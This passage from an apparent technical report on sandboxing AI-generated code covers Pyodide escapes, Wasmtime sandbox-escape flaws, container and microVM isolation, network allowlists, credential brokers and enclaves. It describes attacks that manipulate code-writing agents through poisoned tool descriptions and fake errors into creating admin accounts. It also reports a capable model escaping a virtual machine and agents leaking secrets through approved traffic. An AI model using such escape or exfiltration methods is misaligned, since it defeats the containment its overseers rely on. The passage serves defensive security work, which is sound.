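The study shows that seven separate projects made the same mistake. Flowise's spreadsheet component, which ran Pyodide on the server behind a denylist, is arguably an eighth. The study does not show what share of Pyodide deployments are vulnerable, because after the first two discoveries the researchers used a checklist to look for products with the same pattern, and left some of the candidates they found untested.

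### Which repairs are strong enough?

Tokarev and Pearl recommend an allowlist of Python modules that excludes `ctypes` unless the work requires it. They also recommend compiling Pyodide without the functions that run JavaScript or system commands, then checking the file that customers receive. Removing the functions is the stronger measure, because a program may find a way back to a hidden module but cannot call a function missing from the compiled file.

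Moving Pyodide to Deno, as Grist did, limits what a program can do after it escapes Python but doesn't prevent the escape, so the protection depends on which permissions Deno has. Grist's new set-up still allowed access to environment variables, which often contain keys. Hugging Face's smolagents library already ran Pyodide in Deno, but it had given Deno permission to start other programs because agents' tools needed it. In langchain-sandbox, one escape route used Emscripten's imitation of a system call, which Deno's permission for starting programs did not cover.

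A separate process with limits set by the operating system, which is closer to what n8n chose, is a better boundary because those limits still apply if the guest takes over the JavaScript host. It helps only if the process isn't given secrets such as passwords.

The stlite and cibuildwheel maintainers consider this isolation the deployer's job, and they have a reasonable case. An stlite dashboard normally runs code that its own developer wrote. Only the person who sets up a build job knows which credentials it contains, and a library can't move them somewhere safer.

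The opposing view is that a product should provide the protection it appears to offer. Someone who installs a package with "sandbox" in its name will expect it to contain hostile code, and few people who type a formula into a spreadsheet know that Node.js is involved. Tokarev and Pearl accept part of each view. They think a library can leave isolation to deployers if its documentation clearly says so, as Node.js's does for WASI, but a product that presents its environment as isolated should say which attacks it expects to withstand and what else the deployer must provide.

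This seems right, and it means that the company behind the chart assistant is responsible for isolating the code. The company both makes the product and deploys Pyodide, and it knows that strangers can influence the code.

### Wasmtime's April release

In Cyera's seven products, the Wasm runtime worked as intended. Runtime bugs are rarer, but they can break the memory boundary that everything else relies on.

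On 9 April 2026 the developers of Wasmtime released fixes for 12 security flaws, three times as many as they had announced in all of 2025. They had found 11 of the 12 with language models in a three-week sprint. Several AI agents searched the source code for likely bugs, then tried to confirm each one by triggering it. According to the Bytecode Alliance, the agents found fewer flaws after the first week and no new ones after the second.

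Six of the 11 flaws were in Wasmtime's two compilers, four of them in the newer one, Winch. Three more were in the code that converts text passed between components. The developers had run automated tests on that code using only valid text, and they think tests with invalid text could have found all three. A low-severity flaw could leak data between guests that take their memory from a shared pool, so giving each customer a fresh interpreter keeps their data separate only if the runtime clears memory properly.

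Two of the flaws were critical, with scores of 9.0, and let a guest reach the host's memory. Neither affected the Cranelift compiler on x86-64 processors, historically the most common set-up in production. One was in Winch, which developers have to switch on. Docker's *CVE-2026-34987* describes a working demonstration on ARM64 processors and a theoretical risk on x86-64. It also notes that the flaw could be exploited with or without guard regions around the guest's memory.

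### How a guest can pass a check and still escape

The other critical flaw was in Cranelift on ARM64. Suppose a guest calculates an address by multiplying an index by a power of two and adding a starting position. The compiled code needs this address twice, first to check that it lies inside the guest's memory and then to load the data.

An ARM64 processor can do the multiplication and addition as part of the load, and Cranelift has a rule that merges the three operations into one such instruction. The rule should apply only to certain multiplications, but a mistake in its condition let Cranelift apply it to others, where the merged instruction produces a different address.

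The check and the load could then use different addresses. The correct sum might be too large for 64 bits and wrap round to a small number such as 100. The check would pass for 100, but the load would go to an address far outside the guest's memory. By choosing values carefully, a hostile guest could read and write the host's memory.

Few applications were at risk, because the faulty load could occur only with 64-bit memories and only if the developer had turned off certain protections. Julia's *Wasmtime*, a copy of the advisory for users of the Julia programming language, explains that Wasmtime's default protection against Spectre attacks kept the compiler from producing the faulty load. The score of 9.0 describes the damage if all the conditions are met.

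Formal verification missed this mistake because nobody had updated its model of Cranelift. The proof about the old rules was still true, but it no longer described the program that people ran. Wasmtime also relies on a Google-run service for automatic testing, but that service has no ARM64 machines. The developers do not know whether continuous testing on ARM64 would have found the bug.

### Wasmtime's flaws since April

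The end of the April sprint might have suggested that few serious flaws remained. Several more followed, in both file access and the compiler.

The file flaws concern WASI, through which the host can give a guest read-only access to files. In May, Crichton (2026) announced in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* a release that fixed a way around this restriction. OSV's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 7.5. A guest could empty a file while opening it because the runtime did not check for permission to write. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-56584 · Bytecode Alliance · Wasmtime* (2026) records a similar flaw in July, with a score of 6.5, that let a guest overwrite read-only files through the functions that rename files and create links to them. A later release fixed a more serious flaw, which RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain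 trailing slashes* rates at 8.8. A guest could get out of its permitted directory because the runtime mishandled some paths that ended in a slash.

Two critical flaws in Cranelift, each with a score of 9.9, emerged in October. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that one affected only ARM64 and the other affected every type of processor, including x86-64, which the worst of April's flaws had not affected. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026) explains the cause of the wider flaw. While Cranelift compiles a function, it gives each intermediate value a number and stores that number in a fixed amount of space. In a large enough function, the numbers no longer fit. Cranelift did not detect this, so it could confuse one value with another and produce code that behaved differently from the original function.

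On 4 December the developers fixed another flaw in Cranelift. Machine code often stores a jump as a distance from the current instruction, and OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) reports that some of these distances could overflow at the extremes of their range. The flaw has a score of 9.8 and affects earlier versions of every supported release line, so applications that had updated in October had to update again less than seven weeks later.

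The December flaw and October's ARM64 flaw were both present in Wasmtime's April releases, so the sprint had missed them. When a search stops finding bugs, it may only have reached the limits of its method. October's other flaw affected only versions older than 43, so some users had already removed it through a routine upgrade before it was announced.

### Which of these flaws threaten a Python sandbox?

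The compiler flaws have the highest scores, but attackers can exploit them only by getting Wasmtime to compile a Wasm module they chose. The Hacker News therefore says the risk is greatest for services that compile other people's modules, and cites Fastly's computing platform as a service that runs customers' code with Wasmtime.

The chart assistant would compile only one module, the Python interpreter, which its developer chose. An attacker can influence the Python program, but Wasmtime never compiles it. Running an interpreter inside Wasm therefore gives real but incomplete protection, because a compiler bug could still miscompile the interpreter and an attacker could then look for a Python program that exploits the error.

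The file flaws are easier to reach, because ordinary Python can open, rename and link files. Suppose all requests share one directory of Python library files, and the developer has made the files read-only but let the guest add and remove files there. July's flaw could have let one customer's program replace a library file. The next customer's interpreter would then load the attacker's code, even though each customer had a fresh interpreter.

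Wasmtime has separate permissions for a directory and for the files in it. The May flaw occurred when a guest had full permission for the directory but read-only permission for its files, so the chart assistant should restrict both. It can also make the shared directory read-only at the operating-system level, which would stop the write even if Wasmtime allowed it. For this application, a flaw scored 6.5 may deserve more attention than one scored 9.9.

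### Keeping up with fixes

The Hacker News reports that Wasmtime's developers knew of no attacks using the October flaws. As of 26 October, a US government catalogue of exploited flaws did not list them either. This is reassuring, but a company may not notice a sandbox escape, especially if it does not log what its guests do.

Old versions are a more immediate problem. Wasmtime's developers support every twelfth version for two years and the others for only two months. In October they were supporting versions 36, 48, 49 and 50. Support for version 24 had ended in August, so its users received no fix. A developer who adds Wasmtime to an application and doesn't update it can end up with a sandbox that has several publicly known escapes.

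Language models also change how quickly developers need to update. In May, Crichton, Schneidereit and Wingo (2026) discussed in *Stream*, a public chat for Wasmtime's developers, whether to stop announcing security releases in advance. The concern was that someone who knew a flaw existed could use a language model to find it in the code before the fix came out. Crichton was wary of being the first to change the usual practice, and nine days later he announced the May release a day ahead. The notice gives companies time to prepare, but it also gives attackers with a capable model a day to look for the flaw.

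### Python in the user's browser

A developer can avoid running the model's code on the server. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes a design in which the server sends the user a web page containing Pyodide and the code the model wrote. The user's browser runs the code and draws the chart. The two apps that Liu and colleagues found to be protected worked the same way.

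Pyodide's bridge leads to JavaScript here as well, but that JavaScript runs in a web page rather than on a server. A hostile program would have to escape the browser's sandbox to reach the user's files. Browser makers invest heavily in that sandbox, and most browsers update themselves. Each user's code also runs on that user's machine, which isolates customers from one another and saves the company the cost of computing. NVIDIA considers the design lighter than a virtual machine and more reliable than searching the code for forbidden names.

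Running Pyodide in the browser protects the server better than it protects the user. JavaScript on a page can often send requests as the logged-in user. If the author of the population page has influenced the program, it could use that access to read the customer's other spreadsheets or send the sales figures to a stranger. The developer should run Pyodide in an isolated frame with its own web address, so it can't access the user's session, and block the frame's network requests. NVIDIA's example downloads chart libraries while the page is open, so the developer would need to supply those libraries another way.

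The model's code is also untrusted text that the server puts into a web page. Unless the application encodes it as data, part of it could run as a script in the main page before it reaches Pyodide.

The result is also untrustworthy, because users control their own browsers and can change the chart before sending it back to the server. This matters if the application stores the chart for colleagues or uses the figures in an invoice, but not if users only look at it themselves. The design also does not suit a report that has to run overnight, when no browser is open.

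### Python without a JavaScript host

On a server, the developer can replace Pyodide with an interpreter that needs no JavaScript, as Willison did with the MicroPython sandbox he released in June 2026. The sandbox runs under Wasmtime, so guest code can use only the functions he supplies and has no general bridge to another language.

Willison wanted a package that installs without extra steps, limits memory and running time, and controls access to files and the network. He also wanted variables to survive from one piece of code to the next, which is useful when a user asks several questions about the same table. The interpreter normally runs one program and stops. In Willison's version, it runs a small loop that calls a host function to get more code. The host function waits until new code arrives, so the interpreter keeps running and its variables survive. A service with many users would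 need a separate session for each one, because otherwise users could see each other's variables.

Willison calls the package an alpha release and does not recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk. He asked GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, and it had not succeeded when he wrote about the project. That is a useful first test, but one model's failure is weak evidence that a determined attacker would also fail. Willison hopes that companies with professional security teams will build and publish something similar.

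MicroPython includes only a small part of Python's standard library and cannot run pandas. Developers can also compile CPython, the standard interpreter, for WASI, which gives them nearly the whole language and much of the standard library without Emscripten's JavaScript. Libraries with compiled C code are still difficult to use because WASI has no standard way to load such code while a program is running. Developers have to build it into the interpreter beforehand.

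| | Pyodide on the server | Pyodide in the browser | MicroPython under Wasmtime | CPython for WASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the guest can reach through the host | Whatever Node.js or Deno allows | Whatever the web page can do | Functions that the developer supplies | Files and functions that the developer grants |
| Can it run pandas? | Yes | Yes | No | Only with considerable extra work |
| Who must install runtime updates? | The developer | Usually automatic, through the browser | The developer | The developer |
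| Main weakness | The bridge to the server's JavaScript | The user's session and data, unless the page isolates them | Small language and little testing | Limited support for compiled libraries |

For interactive charts, Pyodide in an isolated browser frame is probably the best of these options, since it supports pandas and keeps the model's code off the server. If the assistant also has to produce scheduled reports, the developer could have the model write simpler programs for MicroPython or CPython. Running Pyodide on the server is defensible only with another boundary around the whole JavaScript process.

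### What machine-written proofs could change

Runtimes have few complete proofs partly because proofs have taken so much work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic carried out the project with Theorem. In some cases Claude found bugs that it had to fix before it could complete the proof.

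A language model wrote these proofs, but a separate program checks every step, so their value depends mainly on the exact statement each one proves. The proofs for a library for RISC-V processors show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They do not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs.

Proofs that take less work to write could help Wasmtime most when its code changes. If a model can revise the proof each time a programmer edits a compiler rule, the proof is less likely to fall behind the code, as it did before April. Developers could also verify parts of the runtime that have so far relied on testing, such as the conversion of text between components.

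They would still have to choose the right properties to prove. A proof of memory safety would not have caught the May and July file flaws, in which the runtime used memory correctly but allowed a forbidden change to a file. Catching them would have required a proof that a guest with read-only access can never alter a file, similar to the one researchers completed for WaVe. In Pyodide, the functions that run JavaScript worked as Emscripten's designers intended, so proving them correct would still have left all seven of Cyera's products open to attack.

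## What else should limit the code in a sandbox?

A Wasm sandbox relies on its runtime, and Wasmtime's critical flaws of 2026 could expose everything in the process that ran the guest. The chart assistant's developer can limit such damage by running that process inside a second boundary. Some software doesn't run in Wasm and needs another kind of boundary. Whatever boundary the developer chooses, hostile code can still misuse the files, tools and network access it is given.

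### Process rules, containers, gVisor and microVMs

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls files, memory and the network. Programs use these through system calls, such as the one that opens a file. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a bug in the kernel's handling of one may let a program take over the machine. The boundaries below differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the sandboxed code can reach.

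The lightest extra limits are rules on the process itself. Two Linux features, seccomp and Landlock, let a program permanently give up access before it runs untrusted code. Seccomp blocks chosen system calls, and Landlock restricts which files and network ports the remaining calls can reach. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two in a tool that needs no administrator rights. The kernel enforces rules that the developer can fix in advance, such as which folders are readable. When a decision depends on what the program does, such as which server it contacts, the kernel pauses the call and a supervisor process decides whether to allow it. The supervisor makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address, so the program can't substitute another address after the check.

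A container gives a program its own view of the machine's files, processes and network. Developers package the program and its libraries in an image, so most Linux software runs unchanged. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, and *Aquifer* (2026) warns that a single vulnerability in it can compromise every customer on the server. Capable models can already find and exploit known types of container weakness, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

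gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called Sentry, is an ordinary program that handles the guest's system calls and needs fewer kinds of call from the host. A companion program, Gofer, handles access to files. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes two drawbacks. gVisor lacks some system calls, so it supports fewer programs than Docker, and it still relies on the host's operating system, so its isolation is weaker than a virtual machine's.

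A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, which handles system calls from the code inside it. To reach the host, an attacker has to find a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine or in the processor. A microVM, such as one run by Amazon's Firecracker, leaves out most of the simulated hardware so that it can start quickly. Kata Containers uses virtual machines to give each container its own kernel. A confidential virtual machine adds the protection of an enclave.

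Engineers compare boundaries by their trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Sandlock is only about 7,000 lines of code, but its trusted computing base includes the whole Linux kernel. Wang and Zheng therefore do not expect it to withstand attacks that exploit kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM for services whose customers may attack one another.

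A virtual machine can fail too. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) reports that a capable model broke out of an ordinary virtual machine on his computer. A machine that runs hostile code should therefore hold as little of value as possible, even if every guest has its own kernel.

### What stronger isolation costs

Published start-up times vary widely because researchers time different things. Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command, which took about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock and 44 times as long under Docker. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) reports a much higher figure for Firecracker than Firecracker's developers do, because it timed the complete start of a container, not just the boot of its virtual machine.

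| | Process rules | Container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the guest shares with the host | The kernel, except for blocked calls | The kernel | The part of the kernel that gVisor uses | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines |
| Main parts that must work correctly | The host kernel and the rules | The host kernel and the container software | gVisor and the part of the kernel it uses | The processor and the virtual machine software |
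| Start-up time listed by Wang and Zheng | 6 ms | 300 ms | 200 ms | 100 ms |
| Complete start-up in *Goldilocks Isolation* | Not tested | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 1.9 s (Kata), 2.4 s (Firecracker) |
| Extra memory | Very little | Little | A second kernel, running as a program | A whole guest kernel |
| Software that runs | Most Linux programs | Most Linux programs | Fewer, because some system calls are missing | Nearly all Linux programs |

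After start-up, how much a sandbox slows code depends on the task. Redis, a widely used database, ran as fast under Sandlock as it did without a sandbox, but at about 76% of that speed in Docker. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents for healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20% to 40%. These delays would make little difference to an agent that waits between half a second and three seconds for each reply from its model.

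Guests that share a kernel can also slow each other down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program alongside up to seven others that made heavy demands on memory. The program slowed down in an ordinary container and in gVisor because all the guests competed for the same locks in the host kernel. Under Firecracker it was slower at first, while the microVM acquired its memory, but after that the other programs did not affect it.

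*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that help estimate how much memory sandboxes need. DSec is the system in which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents, and each group of machines runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. One machine can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. Based on the machines' average memory, that is roughly 0.5 GB per container and 2 GB per microVM. The difference is not all overhead, since the microVMs may run more demanding tasks.

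For data analysis, libraries can take longer to load than the boundary takes to start. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, started a container with pandas and two other large libraries on a machine that had none of the files. It was ready after 17.4 seconds, and downloading and unpacking the libraries took 15 of those. A provider can avoid most of this wait with a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory after the libraries have loaded. The time to prepare a sandbox from a snapshot of M megabytes was about

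0.32 + 0.0031 × M + R seconds

where R is the time needed to load any library missing from the snapshot. A 32 MB snapshot that includes pandas and the charting library Matplotlib would be ready in about 0.42 seconds. If the program also needs seaborn, another charting library, R is 0.3 seconds. A larger snapshot would include seaborn but take longer to restore for everyone. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore build several small snapshots and choose the quickest for each program.

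Snapshots also create a security problem. *Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) explains that a snapshot shared between customers must contain nothing that any customer's code has influenced. Each restored copy must also refresh its source of random numbers, because two identical copies could otherwise generate the same secret key.

Nanvix reduces the overhead of virtual machines by splitting the guest's operating system in two. Each program gets a tiny virtual machine that starts in a few milliseconds, and all of one customer's programs share a larger one that handles files and the network. In a replay of real cloud traffic, Nanvix needed 20 to 100 times fewer servers than existing systems, including Firecracker. But developers have to recompile their software for Nanvix, and one customer's programs are isolated from each other only about as well as containers are.

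Isolation also takes effort. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 people who use AI coding agents, and only 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox. Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had never considered it. The survey was informal and a third of the respondents worked in security, so the share of all users who use a sandbox is probably lower. Current and former sandbox users complained most about networking and having to set up their tools again. Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM for Mac users, to remove these obstacles.

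### When is Wasm enough?

Wasm is enough when a program only does calculations on data the application supplies, using libraries that already work in Wasm. A task needs a fuller operating system if it installs packages, starts other programs or runs a project's tests. A developer may not know in advance whether a task will need one. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent asked for new packages after its first step.

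DSec offers four environments for this reason. Short, self-contained tasks run in containers that are kept ready. Most software engineering tasks run in their own containers. Security-sensitive tasks run in a microVM, and tasks that need Android or a graphical desktop run in a full virtual machine.

Migdał and Hejman's *Sandboxing AI-generated code* describes a product that resembles the chart assistant and for which Wasm proved too limited. Their company, Quesma, has a model write charting code in R, a language for statistics. Quesma first ran the code in each user's browser with WebR, a version of R compiled to Wasm. This worked, often at close to normal speed, but some packages were missing and the developers could not lock each package to a specific version. Users had to download 39 to 92 MB before the first chart appeared, so people at a conference with slow Wi-Fi could not try it. Letting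 the model inspect the data and correct its errors also helps, but each attempt meant more traffic between the browser and the server.

Quesma moved the code to AWS Lambda, a cloud service that runs short programs in Firecracker microVMs. Its developers could now package the exact version of R and every library they needed. They also had to replace protection that the browser had provided automatically, so they blocked access to the public internet and stopped any program after 30 seconds, three times as long as an average chart takes. Amazon ties processor speed to memory, so Quesma pays for 2,048 MB although its code never uses more than 205 MB.

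Quesma moved for reasons other than a security failure. A team whose charts need only common libraries could reasonably stay in the browser. On a server, the chart assistant can run its Wasm interpreter inside a microVM, so an attacker would have to escape both.

### Attacks that never leave the sandbox

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools, originally worked one tool call at a time, with descriptions of all the tools in the model's prompt. In a newer design, which Anthropic and Cloudflare have adopted, the model writes one program that calls several tools from inside a sandbox. If a user wants the average of a column in a huge file, the program reads the file and returns only the average to the model.

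*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on tasks involving ten MCP servers, which provide tools for things like weather data, unit conversion and searching Wikipedia. The code-writing design used fewer tokens and less time on average. It saved more tokens on more complex tasks, because intermediate results no longer passed through the model. The older design often needed dozens of turns, while the code-writing design usually needed a single run.

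The two designs did about equally well on most tasks. On some three-server tasks, the code-writing design did worse because the model left a necessary branch out of its program. The older design could detect such a mistake partway through and recover.

The researchers then identified 16 classes of attack on the code-writing design. Two arise when the model discovers its tools, two when it plans and writes the program, three when the program runs, and three when results return to the model. The other six are things harmful code can do once it is running, such as leaking data or using up memory.

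They tested four of these classes on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using a database of who may open which doors. In each test, the attacker controlled a tool or its description:

- A misleading description made the model reverse a condition, so it listed the wrong people.
- Contradictory instructions trapped the agent in an endless cycle of failing and rewriting its program.
- A tool returned another person's details, and the program looked up that person's doors.
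- A false error message led the model to write a new program that created an unauthorised administrator account.

All four attacks succeeded without escaping the sandbox. The first two also worked on the older design, but the researchers attribute the other two to the code-writing design. They conclude that isolation alone does not stop attacks that use only permitted capabilities.

The models were already old when the study appeared, and the researchers gave the attacker full control of a tool. The tests therefore show what a compromised tool can do, not how often it would succeed against a current model. But whichever model is used, a sandbox will not stop a program from creating an account if the program is allowed to create accounts.

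The researchers' defence inspects the code before it runs and uses a second model to review tool descriptions, results and error messages. It blocked every attack in their tests, but they did not test it against attackers who knew about the defence. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against such attackers.

Removing unneeded functions is more dependable. Answering a question about who may use a door doesn't require a function that creates accounts, so the application can leave that function out of the sandbox. The false error message may still mislead the model, but the model's program can't act on it. Permissions don't help with the tool that returned the wrong person's details, because the program used that tool as intended.

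### Network access

The safest default is to block all egress, meaning network traffic that leaves the sandbox. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) explains the benefit with Willison's observation that serious harm usually requires untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. The chart assistant needs the first two because it combines a stranger's web page with private sales figures, but it can remove the third because the application has already fetched the page.

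Other tasks need some network access. A coding agent, for example, may have to install packages. The usual solution is an allowlist of domains, since the IP addresses behind a service often change. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a Firecracker microVM with no network card. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a program on the host that makes connections for it. This lets the host deal with several known weaknesses of domain allowlists.

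| Weakness | What the host does |
|---|---|
| Name lookups can themselves carry data out | Looks up names itself, so that the guest sends no lookups |
| An approved name can point to an internal address | Refuses internal addresses, whatever the allowlist permits |
| A name's address can change after the check | Connects to the address it checked |
| An encrypted connection can name a different server from the approved one | Requires the names to match and refuses connections that hide the name |

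If the guest tries to connect to a server that is not on the list, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. Approval requests like this work only if they are rare enough for people to read them.

Even a correct allowlist controls only where data goes first. Ghosh's example is a package service that fetches files from elsewhere on request, so it can pass data on. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that researchers found a way to leak data past the allowlist of a widely used commercial sandbox.

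Sandlock can apply narrower rules, such as letting a program read one page on a server but not upload anything. To check encrypted traffic, the host has to decrypt each request, so the guest must accept a certificate that the sandbox supplies. Wang and Zheng also let developers split a task into stages with different permissions. One stage can read private data without network access and pass a result to another that has network access but can't open the original files. A compromised first stage could still hide private data in the result, so the application should restrict the result to a fixed form.

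### Keys that the guest never holds

An agent that uses outside services needs passwords or access keys. If the guest can read a key, hostile code can copy it and use it after the sandbox closes. A credential broker prevents this by keeping the real key on the host.

In Tracekit Box, the guest holds only a placeholder for the real key. When the guest sends a request to an approved server, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key, but only if the key belongs to that server and only in the part of the request where the key should appear. If the server's reply repeats the key, the proxy removes it before passing the reply to the guest.

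*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists properties that a developer can test from inside the sandbox. Code should not be able to find the key in environment variables, files or its own requests. The broker should attach the key only to requests for the intended server. The sandbox should also have no cloud identity of its own, because many cloud machines can request temporary credentials from a special internal address, and code that reaches this address may not need the broker.

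The broker works best when the guest can reach the outside only through it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) places the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway that holds the keys. If a tool bypasses the gateway's checks, it still has no key to use.

A broker prevents theft of the key but not misuse. The guest can still send any request the broker approves, such as one that deletes every record in a database. The developer should therefore give the broker a key with few rights, for example read-only access to a single table.

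### Short sessions and quotas

Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, just as each request should get a fresh interpreter. DSec's fastest environment reuses its containers, with only best-effort cleanup between tasks. That may be acceptable when one company runs its own tasks, but a service with many customers should not rely on best-effort cleanup.

Deleting the sandbox after every answer is wasteful when a user has follow-up questions, so the application can keep it for that user and delete it after a few idle minutes. It can also save the sandbox's state and restore it later. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured about 1.1 seconds to save a session and about 0.4 seconds to restore one in E2B, a sandbox service built on Firecracker. If hostile code has changed the saved state, restoring it brings the change back, so the application should restore a session only for the user who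 created it.

Quotas limit the processor time, memory, disk space and number of processes a guest can use. The strength of a quota depends on what enforces it. Sandlock counts the memory a program requests through certain system calls, which catches accidental overuse, but Wang and Zheng acknowledge that the kernel's own resource limits are stronger against deliberate attacks.

Besides a time limit on each run, the chart assistant needs limits on the number of attempts and on the total time and money that one request can use. In Felendler and colleagues' endless cycle, each program could fail quickly, within its time limit, while the agent kept paying for new attempts. DSec applies a similar rule when agents start further work. An agent can pass on part of its quota, but the parts can't exceed the original.

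The host should keep its own record of what each guest did, because hostile code could alter a log inside the sandbox. In Tracekit Box, a separate program approves and signs a record of each connection and each file that returns to the user's project. Ghosh points out that an intact record does not show that the job was harmless. Tracekit Box is an early version that passes its own 13 end-to-end checks but does not yet use Firecracker's recommended extra layer of protection on the host.

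### Files written by the guest

Files that a guest writes can remain after the sandbox closes. Developers' tools often run or apply files they find in a project, such as editor settings, test configurations and scripts that start automatically. A guest that is allowed to write to the project can therefore leave a file that does nothing in the sandbox but runs with the developer's full rights when a tool on the host opens the project. Commey (2026) notes in *Names Are Not Objects* that most of the escapes in a series of seven worked through host tools in this way.

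Commey traces many such failures to a check that approves a name when the effect depends on what the name refers to. A file with a harmless name may be a link to a password file. A folder may become a code repository or a Python environment because of its contents, whatever the guest names it.

Commey's system, ZTAC, gives the agent no direct access to files, programs or the network. The agent sends each request to a broker on the host, which works out which file or program the request would affect before deciding whether to allow it. When the broker opens a file, it checks that the file is still the one it approved. Any program the broker starts runs in another sandbox with the same rules, and a person has to approve changes to files that host tools might run.

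Commey tested ZTAC and other set-ups against 74 attacks, including replays of ten publicly reported incidents. An allowlist of tools let 66 succeed. Adding the kind of command sandbox that current agents use reduced this to 56. ZTAC let two succeed and held 14 for a person to review. In both successful attacks, the agent hid a secret in traffic to an approved server. The broker searches outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, but it can't recognise every way of encoding one.

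This protection adds a small delay of 4 milliseconds for a minimal request and 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds for each program that Commey measured. The loss of function is more noticeable, as ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only four of seven longer workflows. Commey designed both the system and the attacks, and found eight flaws in the process, so an independent attacker might find more.

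Tracekit Box returns an agent's work as a list of proposed changes. The host decides on each file before writing any of them, and files that could run automatically or affect security need explicit consent. This is safer than letting the guest write directly into the project.

The chart assistant can use a much stricter rule because it expects only one image. The host should open the file without following links, since a guest could replace the image with a link to one of the host's files. The host should then check the file's size and convert it to a new image in a separate sandbox, because a malformed image can exploit a flaw in the software that reads it. The host can delete everything else the guest wrote without opening it.

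## What does an enclave protect, and from whom?

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), protects code and data from the host and whoever controls it, such as the cloud company or an intruder with an administrator's password. This differs from a sandbox, which protects the host from the code.

An enclave alone does not make generated code harmless. It will run a program that leaks the sales figures and hide the program's workings from the operator, so a sandbox or a network rule still has to stop the leak.

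Companies already encrypt data on disks and in network traffic, but programs normally have to decrypt it before they can calculate with it. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. A customer of Microsoft's cloud can therefore rely on Intel to keep Microsoft from reading the data. Some cryptographic methods can calculate on encrypted data without relying on a chip for security. However, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) put the overhead of these methods at two to four orders of magnitude in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, so a one-second calculation could take from 100 seconds to nearly three hours.

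### Memory encryption, access control and measurement

A server keeps most of its data on memory modules that plug into the motherboard, where someone could tap the wires. In an enclave, the processor encrypts data before sending it to these modules and decrypts it when it returns. As *YAVIN* (2026) describes, the encryption engine is part of the memory controller, which handles all traffic between the processor and the modules. The key and the unencrypted data stay inside the processor.

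The processor controls access to the enclave's memory as well as encrypting it, because the host's software runs on the same processor and could otherwise overwrite or swap that memory. AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, keeps a table that records the owner of each page of physical memory, so the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, cannot write to a page that belongs to a protected virtual machine. *Mior* (2026) explains that encryption keeps the memory confidential and the table protects its integrity.

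The third mechanism is measurement. As the enclave loads, the hardware computes a hash of its starting code and data, and changing a single byte produces a different hash. The host can still load a different program, but a customer who checks the hash will notice.

The host still decides when the enclave runs, carries its network traffic and can switch it off, so an enclave cannot guarantee that a service stays available.

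### How the main platforms differ

A small enclave leaves less code to trust but takes more work to use. Intel's SGX encloses part of one process, which Forough and colleagues identify as the narrowest boundary among the platforms they compare. The developer has to divide the application into protected and unprotected parts, and the protected part depends on the untrusted operating system for files and network access. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP enclose a whole virtual machine. An existing application can run inside one with few changes, but its operating system and libraries become part of the trusted computing base.

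| Platform | What it encloses | What must work correctly | Fit for AI workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a process | The processor, Intel's attestation software and the enclosed code | Small components, such as one that holds keys |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The processor, Intel's TDX firmware and everything in the virtual machine | A complete agent or Python service |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The processor, its security coprocessor and everything in the virtual machine | A complete agent or Python service |
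| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | The processor, the firmware that manages realms and everything in the realm | Similar services on newer Arm machines |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a rented one | Amazon's hardware and hypervisor, and everything in the enclave | Services that can work without a disk or a direct network connection |
| NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | Memory and computation on the graphics processor (GPU) | The GPU and its firmware, plus the confidential virtual machine that uses it | Running the model itself |

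Nitro Enclaves mainly keep data away from the customer's own administrators and from other software on the rented machine. Amazon's hypervisor isolates the enclave and Amazon vouches for it, so the customer has to trust Amazon. Intel and AMD aim to protect data from the cloud company too.

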